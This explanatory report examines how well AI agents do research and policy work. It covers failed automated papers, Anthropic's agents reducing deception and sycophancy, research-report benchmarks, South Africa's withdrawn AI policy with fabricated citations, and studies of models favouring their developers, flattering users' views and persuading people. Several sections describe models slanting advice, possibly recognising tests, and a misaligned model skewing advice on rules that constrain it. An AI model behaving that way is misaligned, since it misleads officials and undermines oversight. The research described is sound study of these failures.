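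More money probably wouldn't have helped, because both agents finished with over half their model budget unspent. Each could also get criticism by sending drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. But the reviewer mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the research, which is what they needed to do. It's also unclear how good the reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

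Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, to check whether the first set-up had caused the poor results. The new agent did better at finding a suitable real dataset. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Kirgis and colleagues judged that its experiments were again too small and that its contribution wasn't new. They report no grades from the original authors for this run.

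### How much two rejections can tell us

Before the experiment, twelve of the study's co-authors gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true success rate, two agents would both fail 49% of the time, so the two rejections are only weak evidence against that estimate. The reviews and logs are more informative because they show that the agents made similar mistakes on two quite different questions.

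The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. The agent had worked without seeing his paper, so it could hardly be expected to address that point. A human researcher given the same six days might have failed too, but the study didn't include one.

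Some of the team also publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that this view could have influenced the work and invites people who disagree to join future tests. The team plan to try more papers and newer models.

### Ten problems with a score

In August 2026, Anthropic reported much better results for automated research on problems where success can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to fix ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, inventing facts and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes, received a score from a separate program, and tried again.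 The agents could read one another's results.

For each benchmark, the score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's result $b$ and a perfect result the new result $s$ closes:

$$c = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of $c$, the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes, over three to five benchmarks. If a model resists false beliefs 60% of the time and training raises this to 70%, $c$ is 0.25. With three benchmarks, closing 90% of the gap on two and none on the third gives a mean of zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing only the easiest part of the problem.

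The best methods reduced all ten faults but didn't eliminate them. The improvement carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had never seen. Some runs on agreeing with false beliefs tested which parts of the system mattered. In those runs, the complete system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for fixing one of the faults. The researchers covered seven faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents took the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the best of so many noisy scores inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the top one would appear about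 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

### The same model, different kinds of task

Claude Opus 4.8 powered both Anthropic's agents and the two whose papers the authors rejected, so the underlying model can't explain the difference in results. Anthropic's agents had a score to improve, which probably explains much of the difference, but the studies differed in other ways too. Anthropic built software specifically for its task, and each attempt took minutes. The standards also differed, since beating an untrained model is much easier than satisfying a conference reviewer.

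Someone could also have scored the alarm question by collecting real datasets, marking the cases where accuracy fell, and counting how often an alarm got them right. They would have had to decide which data to use and which earlier methods to beat, and Nguyen criticised those decisions. So a question can be open-ended partly because nobody has yet made it measurable.

For many policy questions, nobody can check a finding on new data. Suppose a think tank studying whether voluntary standards reduce accidents copied Anthropic's approach and let agents try 150 statistical comparisons, keeping whichever showed the clearest benefit. Even if standards had no effect, about seven or eight comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level. Anthropic could check its winning methods on a new benchmark, but each industry has only one history, and the think tank may have already used all the data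 from it.

The think tank might then publish a convincing report with the wrong conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this danger in technical research, where work on tasks that people struggle to supervise could contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. This could happen even if no AI were trying to sabotage the research. The persona and alarm papers posed less of this danger because their faults were obvious to experts.

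### How experts grade long reports

AI companies sell "deep research" agents that search the web and write long reports with citations, a task much closer to ordinary policy work. These reports are hard to grade because a report can be accurate but miss important evidence, or cover all the evidence but draw a poor conclusion. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) argues that long reports therefore rarely have a single reliable test.

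One approach is to ask experts for an overall judgment. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten PhD-level annotators graded 72 reports by six agents on 12 questions from different fields. Three annotators read all six reports on a question without knowing which agent had written them, and scored breadth, depth and overall quality from 1 to 10. *DRBench Pro* used the average as the human verdict. Averaging is a fair way to compare agents, but scores of 3, 6 and 9 have the same average as three scores of 6. For a policy report, that spread might reveal a disagreement about values that the reader needs to know about.

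Another approach is to write a detailed checklist. *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026) uses 9,430 yes-or-no criteria taken from reports by human experts. They cover 132 reports, or about 71 criteria each. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Perplexity built a similar benchmark, DRACO, from requests that people had made to the company's deep research agent. According to Harvard's D3, one expert drafted each checklist, a second revised it, and two more validated it. The team also checked that the current system couldn't easily score above 90%. It found significant progress, especially in how well agents presented their reports, but substantial room for improvement.

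Checklists are easier to dispute than a mark out of ten, but a high score can hide a fatal flaw. Suppose a report on AI standards meets 39 of 40 criteria, covering the right studies, dates and laws, and fails only the one that requires a sound comparison. It scores 97.5% even though its recommendation is worthless. A checklist taken from an expert's report may also give no credit for something important that the expert missed.

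Grading research reports can be partly automated. In *DEER* (2025), a language model judges a report's overall quality with guidance from experts, while a separate process extracts the claims and checks them against outside sources. Checking claims is a much better defined task than judging quality. For example, a model can look up whether a law passed in 2024, but it is harder to determine whether the report gives that law too much weight.

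Tests aimed at policy work often measure something narrower than whether a model gives good advice. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues at RAND, 2026) examined how well models handle existing reports. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, developed by the Washington think tank CSIS with Scale AI, compares models' answers on foreign policy with standardised tasks or human expectations. A model could meet those expectations and still give bad advice if the humans were wrong. The benchmark on the EU AI Act tests whether models can apply a rule, but not whether they could write a better one.

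The GDELT Project's *The Agentic Think Tank* comes closest to doing the whole job. It used Google's Gemini to write background papers on subjects in the news, with sources for each paragraph. This demonstrates that an agent can produce such papers, but an expert would still have to judge whether a minister should rely on them.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Conceptual work comes last in Carlsmith's ordering because no experiment or proof can settle its questions. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) propose rating individual arguments as a partial substitute, since people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular argument is good. For example, supporters and opponents of a proposed pause in AI development could both accept that an objection is irrelevant because the proposal already deals with it.

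For their dataset, experts read a short text defending a position and then an objection to it. They score the objection from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target is and how successfully it attacks that target, and then give it an overall score.

One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what she believes. Another objection is that the second premise hides the moral claim, since if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts all gave this one at least 0.95. Claude Opus 4 gave the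 first objection 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. Both are objections to the same argument and both sound plausible, so telling which one is good requires following the reasoning.

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 objections. In Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, it makes up 60% of a combined score, and two other tests contribute 20% each:

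- A consistency test asks the same model related questions separately. If it gives a 30% chance that a treaty passes, it shouldn't give a 40% chance that the treaty passes and China signs it.
- A multiple-choice test covers decisions in which others can predict what the model will do, or in which it deals with copies of itself.

Epoch AI explains that the argument score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Experts don't agree perfectly, so even an ideal model would score only about 85. If it got 100 on the other two tests, its combined score would be

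$$0.6(85) + 0.2(100) + 0.2(100) = 91$$

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores have risen fairly steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to reach the limit of the argument test in about a year.

That would be real progress, though a high score wouldn't prove that a model has good judgment. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the objections, so a model could do well partly by learning her taste. In the 2025 version, objections written by models were disproportionately weak, while long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could also have scored higher by recognising the style. A model could also give wrong answers that are perfectly consistent with each other.

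The ratings may be more useful for improving models than for certifying them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* explores whether developers can train models on the ratings. Cooper and colleagues also had one model write new objections and gave another model rated examples before having it rate the new ones. They found its ratings fairly accurate. Developers could use this method as an imperfect test of how well a model finds objections, without having experts rate each one. But they would need fresh ratings from other experts to tell whether training had improved the model's reasoning or only its ability to score well with the judge.

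### Proposed tools for strategic awareness

Forethought has proposed designs, without test results, for three tools to help organisations understand their situation and options. The first would provide forecasts on demand, much like existing automated forecasters, but would be as easy to use as a web search.

The second would automate scenario planning. Suppose a foreign ministry wants to know what might happen if it proposed a treaty limiting the size of AI training runs. The tool would work roughly like this:

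1. It helps the ministry to fill in the details, such as the proposed limit and which countries hear about it first.
2. It identifies the main governments and companies and researches each one.
3. Language models play those actors, and a "game master" model decides what their choices lead to.
4. It repeats the simulation hundreds of times.
5. It reports how often each outcome occurred and which decisions made the most difference.

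Forethought thinks a basic version is already feasible and could help people consider possibilities they would have missed. Treating the results as probabilities is a problem because, as with simulated panels of experts, repetition doesn't remove a shared error. If the game master exaggerates governments' willingness to walk out of talks, thousands more simulations will exaggerate it too. Developers could test the method on past events, but Forethought accepts that such tests can't fully show whether the scenarios capture how the world works.

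Another objection came from a reader with experience of scenario planning, who responded to Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* that much of the benefit comes from getting the relevant people in a room to think about the future. If officials receive four finished scenarios instead, they may lose the skill of thinking this way and leave out options that only they would have known about. The ministry could still hold the meeting and use the tool to challenge what the officials came up with.

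The third tool would automate open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. A journalist could click on an AI company's call for regulation and see several possible motives, with evidence from its financial reports and past conduct. Thinking of plausible motives is easy, but public information may not reveal which is correct. Companies that expected this analysis would have more reason to be careful about what they disclosed. Forethought suggests practising on cases where the truth eventually comes out, such as how companies behave around their earnings reports.

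Forethought expects the tools to do more good than harm but says this judgment is worth revisiting. The tools could help people plot against the public interest, and if the results keep improving with more computing power, the richest users would benefit most.

### Who chooses the question?

In all of these tests, people chose the questions. Africa and Nguyen helped write the research agents' questions, Anthropic's researchers selected the ten faults, and benchmark designers decided what the reports should cover. Anthropic's agents did just as well when they chose their own starting idea as when they began with a human researcher's, but they were only choosing how to fix a fault that people had already selected.

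*Can AI Do Strategy?*, an essay in the management journal *Strategy Science*, divides strategic questions into four levels. The essay is about businesses, but the levels also apply to AI policy.

| Question | Example in AI policy | Suggested work for AI | Suggested work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen if this continues? | How many AI accidents will companies report next year? | Make forecasts | Decide which outcomes matter |
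| What happens if we do this? | Would more inspections reduce accidents? | Estimate the effect | Set the goals and weigh the trade-offs |
| What if we tried something new to us? | Would aviation-style licensing work for AI? | Find similar cases and evidence | Judge whether the comparison holds |
| What would make a new outcome possible? | How could rival states verify a limit on AI training? | Combine ideas and test them for weaknesses | Define the problem and commit to a plan |

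According to the essay, AI will first be used for strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, even if the hardest reasoning is needed elsewhere. If so, a ministry might get excellent forecasts of whether an AI bill will pass and gradually spend less time considering whether it should pass.

Some of the work in the third column already looks useful. Africa and Nguyen were impressed by the agents' literature reviews, although the agents' papers cited only 16 and 36 works, compared with 52 and 69 in the human authors' papers. A researcher on the standards project could ask an agent to find earlier studies, compare five countries' reporting rules against the researcher's criteria, and raise objections to a draft. The researcher can check each of these separately, starting with whether the studies exist, since models sometimes fabricate references. The research agents did badly at deciding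 which objection should end the project.

Choosing a good question can matter more than answering one well. *Macrostrategy research*, an 80,000 Hours career guide to work on the largest questions about humanity's future, says that researchers looking for neglected issues pioneered the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Anthropic now works on the subject. According to the guide, macrostrategy researchers rarely get clear feedback, and their work depends on noticing which questions matter. Probably only dozens of people do this research full time on questions relevant to AI, so there are few examples to train a model on and few experts to grade its work. 80,000 Hours expects that AI tools may make the research easier, but thinks it would be unwise to count on automating it soon.

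Developers could test whether AI can choose good research questions by training a model only on documents from before, say, 2010 and asking it which neglected problems deserved attention. Experts could then check whether its list included any that later proved important. This check would give no credit for an excellent question that nobody pursued, so experts would also have to judge the unfamiliar suggestions on their merits.

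## Fabricated sources in South Africa's draft AI policy

In April 2026, the South African government published a draft national AI policy that cited some articles that did not exist, and it withdrew the draft after 16 days. The government had not looked up the sources before publication, though this is about the easiest way to test a report. The draft proposed several new bodies, including an AI safety institute, and called for human oversight of AI. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) points out that the policy's drafters had not applied human oversight themselves.

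### From Cabinet approval to withdrawal

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies began work on the policy in 2024. Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026, with a special sitting on 1 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The department published it on 10 April and gave the public two months to comment.

On 24 April the organisation Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The news site News24 then published its own review of the 67 references. It found that at least six were fictitious but could not establish the exact number. News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) lists five of them. One cites an "AI Policy Journal"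 that doesn't seem to exist. The other four name real journals, so a reviewer who checked only whether the journals exist would have caught one of the five.

The department at first described these as "minor referencing discrepancies" that didn't affect the policy's substance. On 26 April Malatsi rejected that view and withdrew the draft, saying the failure had compromised its credibility. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the official notice of withdrawal followed on 12 June.

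The department may have been right about the substance in a narrow sense. *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Malatsi later told MPs few people had contested the draft's content before the fakes came to light. But any part of the policy that relied on the invented articles lacked that support, and if no part relied on them, they only made the draft look better researched than it was. Either way, readers had good reason to doubt the other 61 references.

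### What the minister established

Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* reproduces Malatsi's statement of 26 April, in which he confirmed only that the list contained fictitious sources. He said "the most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. By May he was more definite. *South Africa Appoints Independent Panel to Rebuild Draft AI Policy* reports that he told MPs the drafters had used generative AI irresponsibly.

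Also in May, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary committee that two suspended officials had acknowledged that ChatGPT was used to edit the draft. But she traced the false references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. Moonstone reports that when the committee's chair asked whether the false references had entered the policy from that document, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it and said the investigation was continuing.

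The Chilean explanation looks incomplete. All five fakes that News24 listed are about Africa, and four have "South Africa" in the title, so a Chilean document would have had little reason to cite them. Perhaps someone asked a chatbot to adapt the Chilean text for South Africa and it adapted the references too, but this is speculation. Requiring officials to disclose their own use of ChatGPT wouldn't stop them from copying false references out of somebody else's document. Looking up every reference would catch the fakes wherever they came from.

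### Who could have caught it

The draft went through several rounds of review before anyone outside the government looked at its references. The table combines accounts from the May hearing with an earlier parliamentary briefing that Baker McKenzie (2026) describes.

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Editing | Officials did not disclose the use of ChatGPT |
| Departmental review | The department had no system for verifying references |
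| Minister's office | Malatsi's team commented on the drafts but did not check each reference |
| Briefing to Parliament | Officials presented the policy's main pillars |
| Cabinet | Ministers approved the draft for public comment |
| Public comment | Outsiders found the fakes in about two weeks |

*Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi said in September that his side had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards. He also admitted that nobody had looked closely at the bibliography, according to *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026). Both can be true, because a minister reads a draft to see whether he agrees with it, which he can do without checking its sources. Another reviewer adds little protection if they read for the same things as the last one.

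### Why nobody spent six hours on it

If looking up a reference takes five minutes, checking all 67 would take just over five and a half hours. A partial check would probably have been enough to stop publication. If six of the 67 were fake, an official who looked up 25 at random would have spent about two hours and had about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the fakes.

Five minutes may be too short to identify a fake source, since it's harder to show that an article doesn't exist than to find one that does. News24 had to ask journal editors, but an official inside the department could have asked the drafters for a copy.

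Nobody did this, most likely because it was nobody's job. According to ITWeb, Malatsi told the committee that the department had relied on people to disclose their use of AI and had no internal checks for when they didn't. Anyone who received the draft later could reasonably assume that the drafters had read what they cited, and several people had already approved it by the time it reached Cabinet.

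Reviewers may also have trusted the references too much because they looked complete. A reference with authors, volume and page numbers used to be decent evidence that somebody had seen the source, because inventing one took some effort and could end a career. A language model can now generate a fake one in a second without anyone intending to deceive, so a complete reference is much weaker evidence that the source is real.

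Looking up an article requires no knowledge of AI, so lack of expertise doesn't explain much about the fabricated sources, even though Malatsi conceded to MPs that the government lacked the capability to lead policy development in such a fast-moving field.

Lack of money is not a convincing explanation either. Bhattacharya's *AI hallucinations force South Africa to withdraw national AI policy* describes the draft as part of a wider pattern of AI errors in government documents, including a $1.2 million report by the consultancy Deloitte in Canada. At an assumed $100 an hour, checking a list as long as South Africa's would have cost about $560, or 0.05% of Deloitte's fee. South Africa's department wrote its own draft and the Canadian report came from a large outside firm, so neither writing a document in-house nor hiring a firm guarantees that someone will check the sources. A government that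 buys reports could at least withhold part of the fee until someone has looked them up.

### How common false references are

Academic publishing has the same problem. A study reported by GMX found at least one fictitious citation in more than 2.5% of academic papers published in 2025 (over 110,000 papers), up from 0.3% in 2024. The figure is second-hand, and it presumably depends on error-prone software, since nobody could check millions of bibliographies by hand. Still, an eightfold rise in one year is hard to explain without AI.

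These percentages are shares of papers, not of references. If a typical paper has 40 references and each affected paper contains one fake, about one reference in 1,600 is fake, compared with at least one in 11 in the South African draft. Fakes probably cluster, because someone who pastes in one generated reference is likely to paste in several. If so, finding one fake is a good reason to check the whole list, and checking a small random sample works better than it would if fakes were spread evenly.

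### A real source can still be the wrong one

Suppose a think tank writes that voluntary standards reduce industrial accidents, and cites a study of lift safety in one country. The study exists, so the reference passes the first check. But the study found fewer accidents only where inspectors enforced the standard, which made it effectively mandatory. To notice this, a reviewer has to open the study and compare the relevant passage with the sentence in the report. At half an hour per reference, checking 67 references would take 33.5 hours.

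The report could still mislead if every source supported the sentence that cites it. There might be three other studies that found no effect, which the think tank either missed or left out. No amount of work on the 67 references would reveal this, because the problem is in what the list doesn't contain. The reviewer would need to search the literature independently or ask somebody who already knows it. (An author with an agenda can also produce a slanted report in which every citation is accurate.)

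Fabricated references are therefore the most obvious of these faults, and probably the least harmful per case once someone checks. A misread study does more lasting damage because a reader who looks it up will find a real article and may not check further. News24 mainly investigated whether the sources in the South African draft existed, and didn't establish whether the real ones supported what the drafters wrote.

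Drafters could make the second check much quicker by giving, with each reference, the passage they relied on and a link to it. A reviewer could then compare two paragraphs in a few minutes instead of searching a whole article. It would also be harder to supply a passage from an article that doesn't exist, but a model could invent one, so the reviewer would have to follow at least some of the links.

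### What automated checking can catch

Looking up references is easy to automate. A program can extract each title, author and journal from the reference list, search databases of publications for them, and flag any reference without a close match. The researcher Damien Charlotin built software to find invented citations, and it flagged at least four in the South African draft, according to Techdirt.

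One document is too little to establish such a tool's recall or precision, and its precision also depends on how common fakes are. A hypothetical tool might catch 95% of fakes and wrongly flag 5% of real references. On a list like South Africa's, with six fakes and 61 real references, it would catch about six fakes and raise three false alarms, which an official could clear up in 15 minutes. If a publisher ran it on 16,000 references, ten of them fake, it would catch nine or ten fakes and raise about 800 false alarms. A ministry with one draft to publish could manage with a mediocre tool, but the publisher would need a much more precise one.

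False alarms would be more common for some kinds of sources than for others. Some entries in the South African list were submissions to the government's own inquiry, which an academic database wouldn't contain. Books, old reports and articles in small local journals are also easy to miss. If officials treated "not in the database" as "fake", drafters would learn to cite well-indexed foreign journals instead. That would go against the advice of the country's Academy of Science, which calls for support for African knowledge systems and local datasets, and warns that AI may reproduce existing inequalities in who produces knowledge (ASSAf, 2026). A flag should therefore lead to a request for the document, not to automatic deletion.

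Language models can also help with the harder checks. If the department had access to the full text of each source, a model could pick out the passage that best supports the claim for a person to judge. It could also search for studies that reached the opposite conclusion, although finding none wouldn't prove that none exist. A department that runs only the existence check should say so, because a label such as "references verified" would suggest to most readers that somebody had read the sources.

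### The redraft

Malatsi appointed a panel of seven unpaid experts to advise the officials drafting a new version. Mzekandaba reports that the panel must assess whether the policy positions are sound and the evidence is adequate, and may recommend removing parts of the draft. It must also recommend real, published sources to replace the fictitious ones.

That last task could go wrong. If a claim rested on an article that doesn't exist, the drafters should ask whether the claim is true before they look for something else to cite. There are so many articles about AI policy that someone looking to support a sentence will usually find one that seems to. The reference list would then pass every check the first draft failed, but the sentence might be no better supported than before. The panel can avoid this by reviewing the positions first and deleting any it can't support.

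The department has also adopted internal rules on using AI and says it wants stronger verification, not just disclosure. That seems right, since the officials most likely to paste in unchecked references may also be the least likely to disclose that they used AI. ASSAf also asks for traceable evidence and independent expert scrutiny as well as disclosure. MPs worried that the two suspended officials would become scapegoats for a failure of oversight, and Malatsi accepted that the department had a problem with its systems as well as its people.

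In May the department planned to publish the new draft for comment in January 2027, but according to Whitehead the public will not see it before March. On 17 November officials were due to update the parliamentary committee, but the acting director-general was at a technology festival and the official who attended said she had no mandate to lead the briefing. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* reports that the drafting team had until 30 November to give the minister its revised text. If the new timetable holds, public comment will reopen nearly eleven months after the first draft appeared.

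## Bias in AI advice on AI policy

Bias in a draft with genuine references is much harder to notice than a fabricated reference, which anyone can look up. AI policy is a special case because the company that built the model has money at stake in the answer, as it rarely would with advice about fishing quotas. For example, a ministry might ask a language model whether AI developers should pay for all the damage their systems cause, even if they took reasonable care. Such a rule could cost the model's developer a great deal.

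Stricter rules can also benefit the developer. A large company might welcome an expensive licensing scheme that its smaller competitors couldn't afford, or a ban on publishing model weights if it never publishes its own. A model's advice in favor of regulation could therefore still serve its developer's interests.

### Do models go easy on their developers?

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and gave them to 21 models, three from each company. Their 25 prompts included requests for a summary and questions about whether the user should boycott the company. Other models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on tone, substance and whether it left out damaging facts, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

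The analysis estimates how much more favourably a company's models treat stories about that company than stories about others. It adjusts for the fact that some companies have worse scandals and some models treat all companies more favourably. A result of 0 means no favouritism, while 1 would mean that the models always gave their own company the most favourable treatment possible and every other company the least.

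| Company | Favouritism | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The xAI result amounts to about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's to about 0.14. The last three companies' models showed no significant favouritism. The newest models from the first four companies tended to show the least favouritism. This could be progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested.

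Two of the prompts concerned regulation. One story reported OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. When the researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, it said no and added, "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." Finke and Casper chose this as an extreme example, and the answer may be right. They don't report results for the regulation prompts separately, so the size of the bias in policy advice is unknown.

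Averaging the scores also hides whether the slant is in the wording or in the recommendation. A model could describe a scandal gently and still recommend strict rules. An editor can correct slanted wording, but correcting a slanted recommendation requires redoing the analysis.

The experiment doesn't show why the bias exists. A company might introduce it deliberately, or by accident, for instance by training the model on its employees' writing. A misaligned model could also deliberately slant its advice about the rules meant to constrain it.

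### Slant in the choice of evidence

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to policy research. A user has an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another. The user asks only for relevant research papers, with two-sentence summaries, on whether interesting work matters most. The researchers varied the companies' names and had a language model score how strongly each summary argued for leaving.

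Claude models' summaries supported leaving a job more strongly when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini models were slightly biased against Google, their developer. One paper argues that employees can make a dull job more interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when Anthropic was making the offer, and in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. Its summaries of the paper also supported leaving more strongly in the first case, with a score of 60 out of 100, compared with 53 in the second.

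Advice can be slanted in this way without containing a false statement or a recommendation. A literature review on AI licensing, for example, could cite studies of licensing's costs more often than studies of its benefits.

The pattern was similar when a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic, OpenAI's models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank companies because they developed their tests mainly on Claude models.

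A model's moral preferences can also affect its estimates. In another test, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. An unbiased model's estimates would send the donation to the good cause about half the time. The rate was about 90% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 58% for GPT-5.6.

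AI rules can have thresholds too. Suppose a law applied only to systems with at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A model trained to prefer safe outcomes might raise its estimate of a system's risk above 1%, even if this hurt the model's developer.

### Do models favour AI itself?

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate salaries for 2,004 American jobs, half of them in AI. They matched each AI job with a similar job outside AI. On average the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

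An AI job title raised the models' pay estimates by 10.2% when the location, industry and other details stayed the same, although actual pay in the matched AI jobs was only 2.7% higher. The models also overestimated the number of degrees and other qualifications awarded by AI programmes, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. Both kinds of estimate were biased towards AI in all 11 models.

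AI also appeared in 75% of the models' top-five lists when users asked what to study, where to invest, or which career or business to pursue, usually in first place. This is weaker evidence of bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear on such lists.

None of these questions concerned policy, but policy analysis depends on similar estimates. Suppose a rule would prevent $105 million of damage and delay AI products worth $100 million, so it is worth having. If a model overvalues the products by 10%, the rule appears to cost $5 million more than it saves. The resulting recommendation against the rule would be wrong, even though the report may contain no language that favours AI.

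### Answers that depend on the question and the user

A model's advice can also depend on who is asking and how they word the question. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight and three closed models on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in their terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones.

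The average shift was 0.74 points on a five-point scale. It rose to 1.14 when the questions included claims favouring one side, but that figure partly measures whether the model agreed with the claims. Answers also moved towards the user's stated ideology, which had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education.

An official who asks about "safeguards for advanced AI" might therefore get different advice from one who asks about "restrictions on AI developers". This extrapolates from immigration, and models may be more or less sensitive to wording on AI policy.

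Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effects of a user's opinion and political identity. They gave 13 models short news items based on 450 American policy dilemmas, some of them about technology. The user supplied an opinion, a political label, both or neither. Models that moved most towards a stated opinion were not necessarily those that moved most in response to a label. Supplying both generally had less effect than the sum of the two separate effects.

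The study also distinguishes between loaded wording, leaving out one side's facts, treating one position as the only defensible one, and making moral judgments that go beyond the evidence. A test for bias in AI policy advice could use the same categories to find out whether a draft needs editing or new research.

Earlier audits have often found that models lean towards left-liberal positions, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note in their review. The implications for AI policy are unclear, since views on it don't divide neatly between left and right. Models' tendency to agree with the user may be the larger problem. A minister who opposes an AI bill and a colleague who supports it could each receive an analysis that confirms their view, and both might take it for independent advice.

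### How much could a slant change people's minds?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, later extended) is a large study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

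The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. When the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could rarely tell when their partner was making things up.

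These findings are worrying for policy advice, which is often a long document full of claims the reader has no time to check. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that AI suppliers could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to their models, because suppliers can decide which positions the models will argue for.

However, the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. They didn't test whether an unrequested slant in supposedly neutral advice sways people. Their participants were paid survey-takers, who had less reason to check the claims than an official who answers to colleagues and critics. The study is a reason to take slant seriously, but we can't use it to estimate how many policy decisions a slant would change.

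The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who returned five to ten months later. This is reassuring about public opinion but less so about a minister, because a minister only has to stay persuaded until the decision is made.

### Agreement between institutes

Legislators often take agreement between independent institutes as evidence that a recommendation is sound. Suppose five think tanks all support an AI bill. Each is right 70% of the time, and an MP initially thinks the bill is equally likely to be good or bad. If $k$ of the analyses are independent, the odds that the bill is good are

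$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^k$$

to one. The table shows what happens if some think tanks simply adopt the conclusion of a language model that is also right 70% of the time.

| How the five think tanks reached their view | $k$ | Chance that the bill is good |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate analyses | 5 | 98.6% |
| Three used one model and two used another | 2 | 84.5% |
| All five used the same model | 1 | 70% |

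Real institutes edit drafts and add their own knowledge, so the true figure would usually be somewhere between these cases. Unlike the designer of a simulated expert panel, who knows that all the personas run on one model, an MP reading reports from five institutes may not know that they all used the same model.

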